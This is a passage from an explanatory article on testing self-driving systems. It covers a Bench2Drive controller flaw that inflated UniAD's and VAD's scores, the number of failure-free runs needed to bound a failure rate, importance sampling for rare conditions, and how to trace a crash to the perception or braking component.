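Under the original comfort score, systems with high driving scores also appeared to give a rougher ride. With the corrected score, this relation is no longer detectable when systems are compared at equal speed, although eight systems are too few to rule out a weak one. The study found no fault with Bench2Drive's progress measure, efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic. Faster systems tended to be less comfortable under the corrected score, as expected.

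### When the benchmark does the steering

A second defect affects the driving score itself. Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle from the network's planned path and another from the direction of the next point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is tracking its path badly. In some scenarios, this replaced the network's steering in more than half of all frames, correcting the drift that closed-loop tests are supposed to expose.

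The route points were wrong too. In the training data they were typically 5 m ahead of the car, but in the test they were typically 65 m ahead for UniAD and 17 m for VAD. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected both problems on ten routes:

| System | Default score | Network always steers | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no camera | 48.6 | – | – |

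Under the default rules, UniAD and VAD scored about equally well, and neither did much better than a program that ignores the camera and steers towards the route points. With the corrections, the two models' scores differed by 33 points.

Testing on ten routes may exaggerate the effect. On all 220 routes, UniAD scored 37.6 with both corrections, compared with its published score of 45.8. Only two of the eight systems use the default controller, so its steering doesn't affect most of the other scores. Anyone who saved detailed logs can use them to correct the comfort scores without driving the routes again.

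### How many runs are enough?

The limit of about $3/n$ for error-free images also applies to independent drives without a failure. It comes from setting the chance of $n$ clean runs to 5%, where $p$ is the failure rate per run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 1%. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. The three clean runs in Munich are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

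Showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. At half an hour each, as in the simulations by Ul Haq and colleagues, that would take one simulator 171 years, or a thousand simulators about two months. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. If the developers then fix the fault, they strictly speaking have to start again, because the system has changed.

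The bound also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet. Bench2Drive's 220 routes deliberately cover difficult situations, so passing all of them wouldn't show that a car fails on fewer than 1.4% of ordinary trips. Three million simulated runs without a failure would limit the failure rate only in the simulator. In the model-car study, 29% of the distorted laps that went well in simulation failed on the real track.

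### Testing rare conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. If conditions $x$ occur with probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

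Suppose one drive in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in front of a low sun, and the car fails on 1% of those drives, or one drive in a million overall. A tester who ran 10,000 random drives would probably see no failures. If the tester instead included the pedestrian and the sun in half of the 10,000 runs, about 50 would fail. Each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, which is the scenario's frequency in real driving divided by its frequency in the test. The estimated failure rate is therefore $50 \times 0.0002/10{,}000$, or one in a million.

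This estimate depends on the assumed frequency of low sun with a pedestrian. If the true frequency is one drive in 1,000, the failure rate is ten times higher than estimated. The tester also has to know which conditions are dangerous. The other 5,000 runs had no failures, which shows only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below 0.06%, or 600 in a million. An unknown problem could therefore cause hundreds of times as many failures as the known one.

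Waymo (2026) describes using a video-generating model to prepare its cars for situations they would rarely meet on the road. Tests in generated scenes can expose failures, but they don't give a failure rate unless we know how often each situation occurs.

### Which component failed?

A crash in a closed-loop test doesn't show whether to fix the network, the planner or the controller. The standard way to find out is to replace one component with a perfect one and repeat the run. Fremont and colleagues used this method to trace the taxiing system's failures to its network.

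The answer isn't always that clear. Take the earlier example of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s with a pedestrian 20 m ahead:

| | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the pedestrian at once | Stops after 15.0 m | Stops after 12.8 m |
| Detects the pedestrian after 0.5 s | Needs 21.7 m and crashes | Stops after 19.5 m |

Either perfect perception or harder braking prevents the crash. An engineer who tried only one of these changes would blame just the detector or just the brakes, depending on the change. Testing all four combinations of perception and braking shows that the crash happens only when imperfect perception and weak braking occur together.

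Replacing a component for the whole run can also be misleading, because the car may take a different path and never reach the dangerous situation. Restarting the simulation from a saved state shortly before the crash avoids this. Engineers can make the replacement at different moments to find the last point at which better perception would have helped.

Comparing the driving scores of different systems doesn't isolate the effect of perception errors, because the systems' planners also differ. For example, CaRL and PDM-Lite both receive the true state from the simulator, yet CaRL has a lower driving score than TFv6, which works from sensor data.

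An end-to-end network may have no separate estimate to replace, and even when it has one, the planner may hardly use it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that UniAD handles perception and prediction well but that its planner makes little use of the results. If so, perfect perception might not improve UniAD's driving much, and only examining the parts would show why.

Once engineers know which component to fix, they can return to testing it alone. For the car that brakes at 6 m/s², the limit was three missed images in a row. Engineers can check whether each new version of the detector stays within that limit on thousands of recorded approaches, without simulating the drive.
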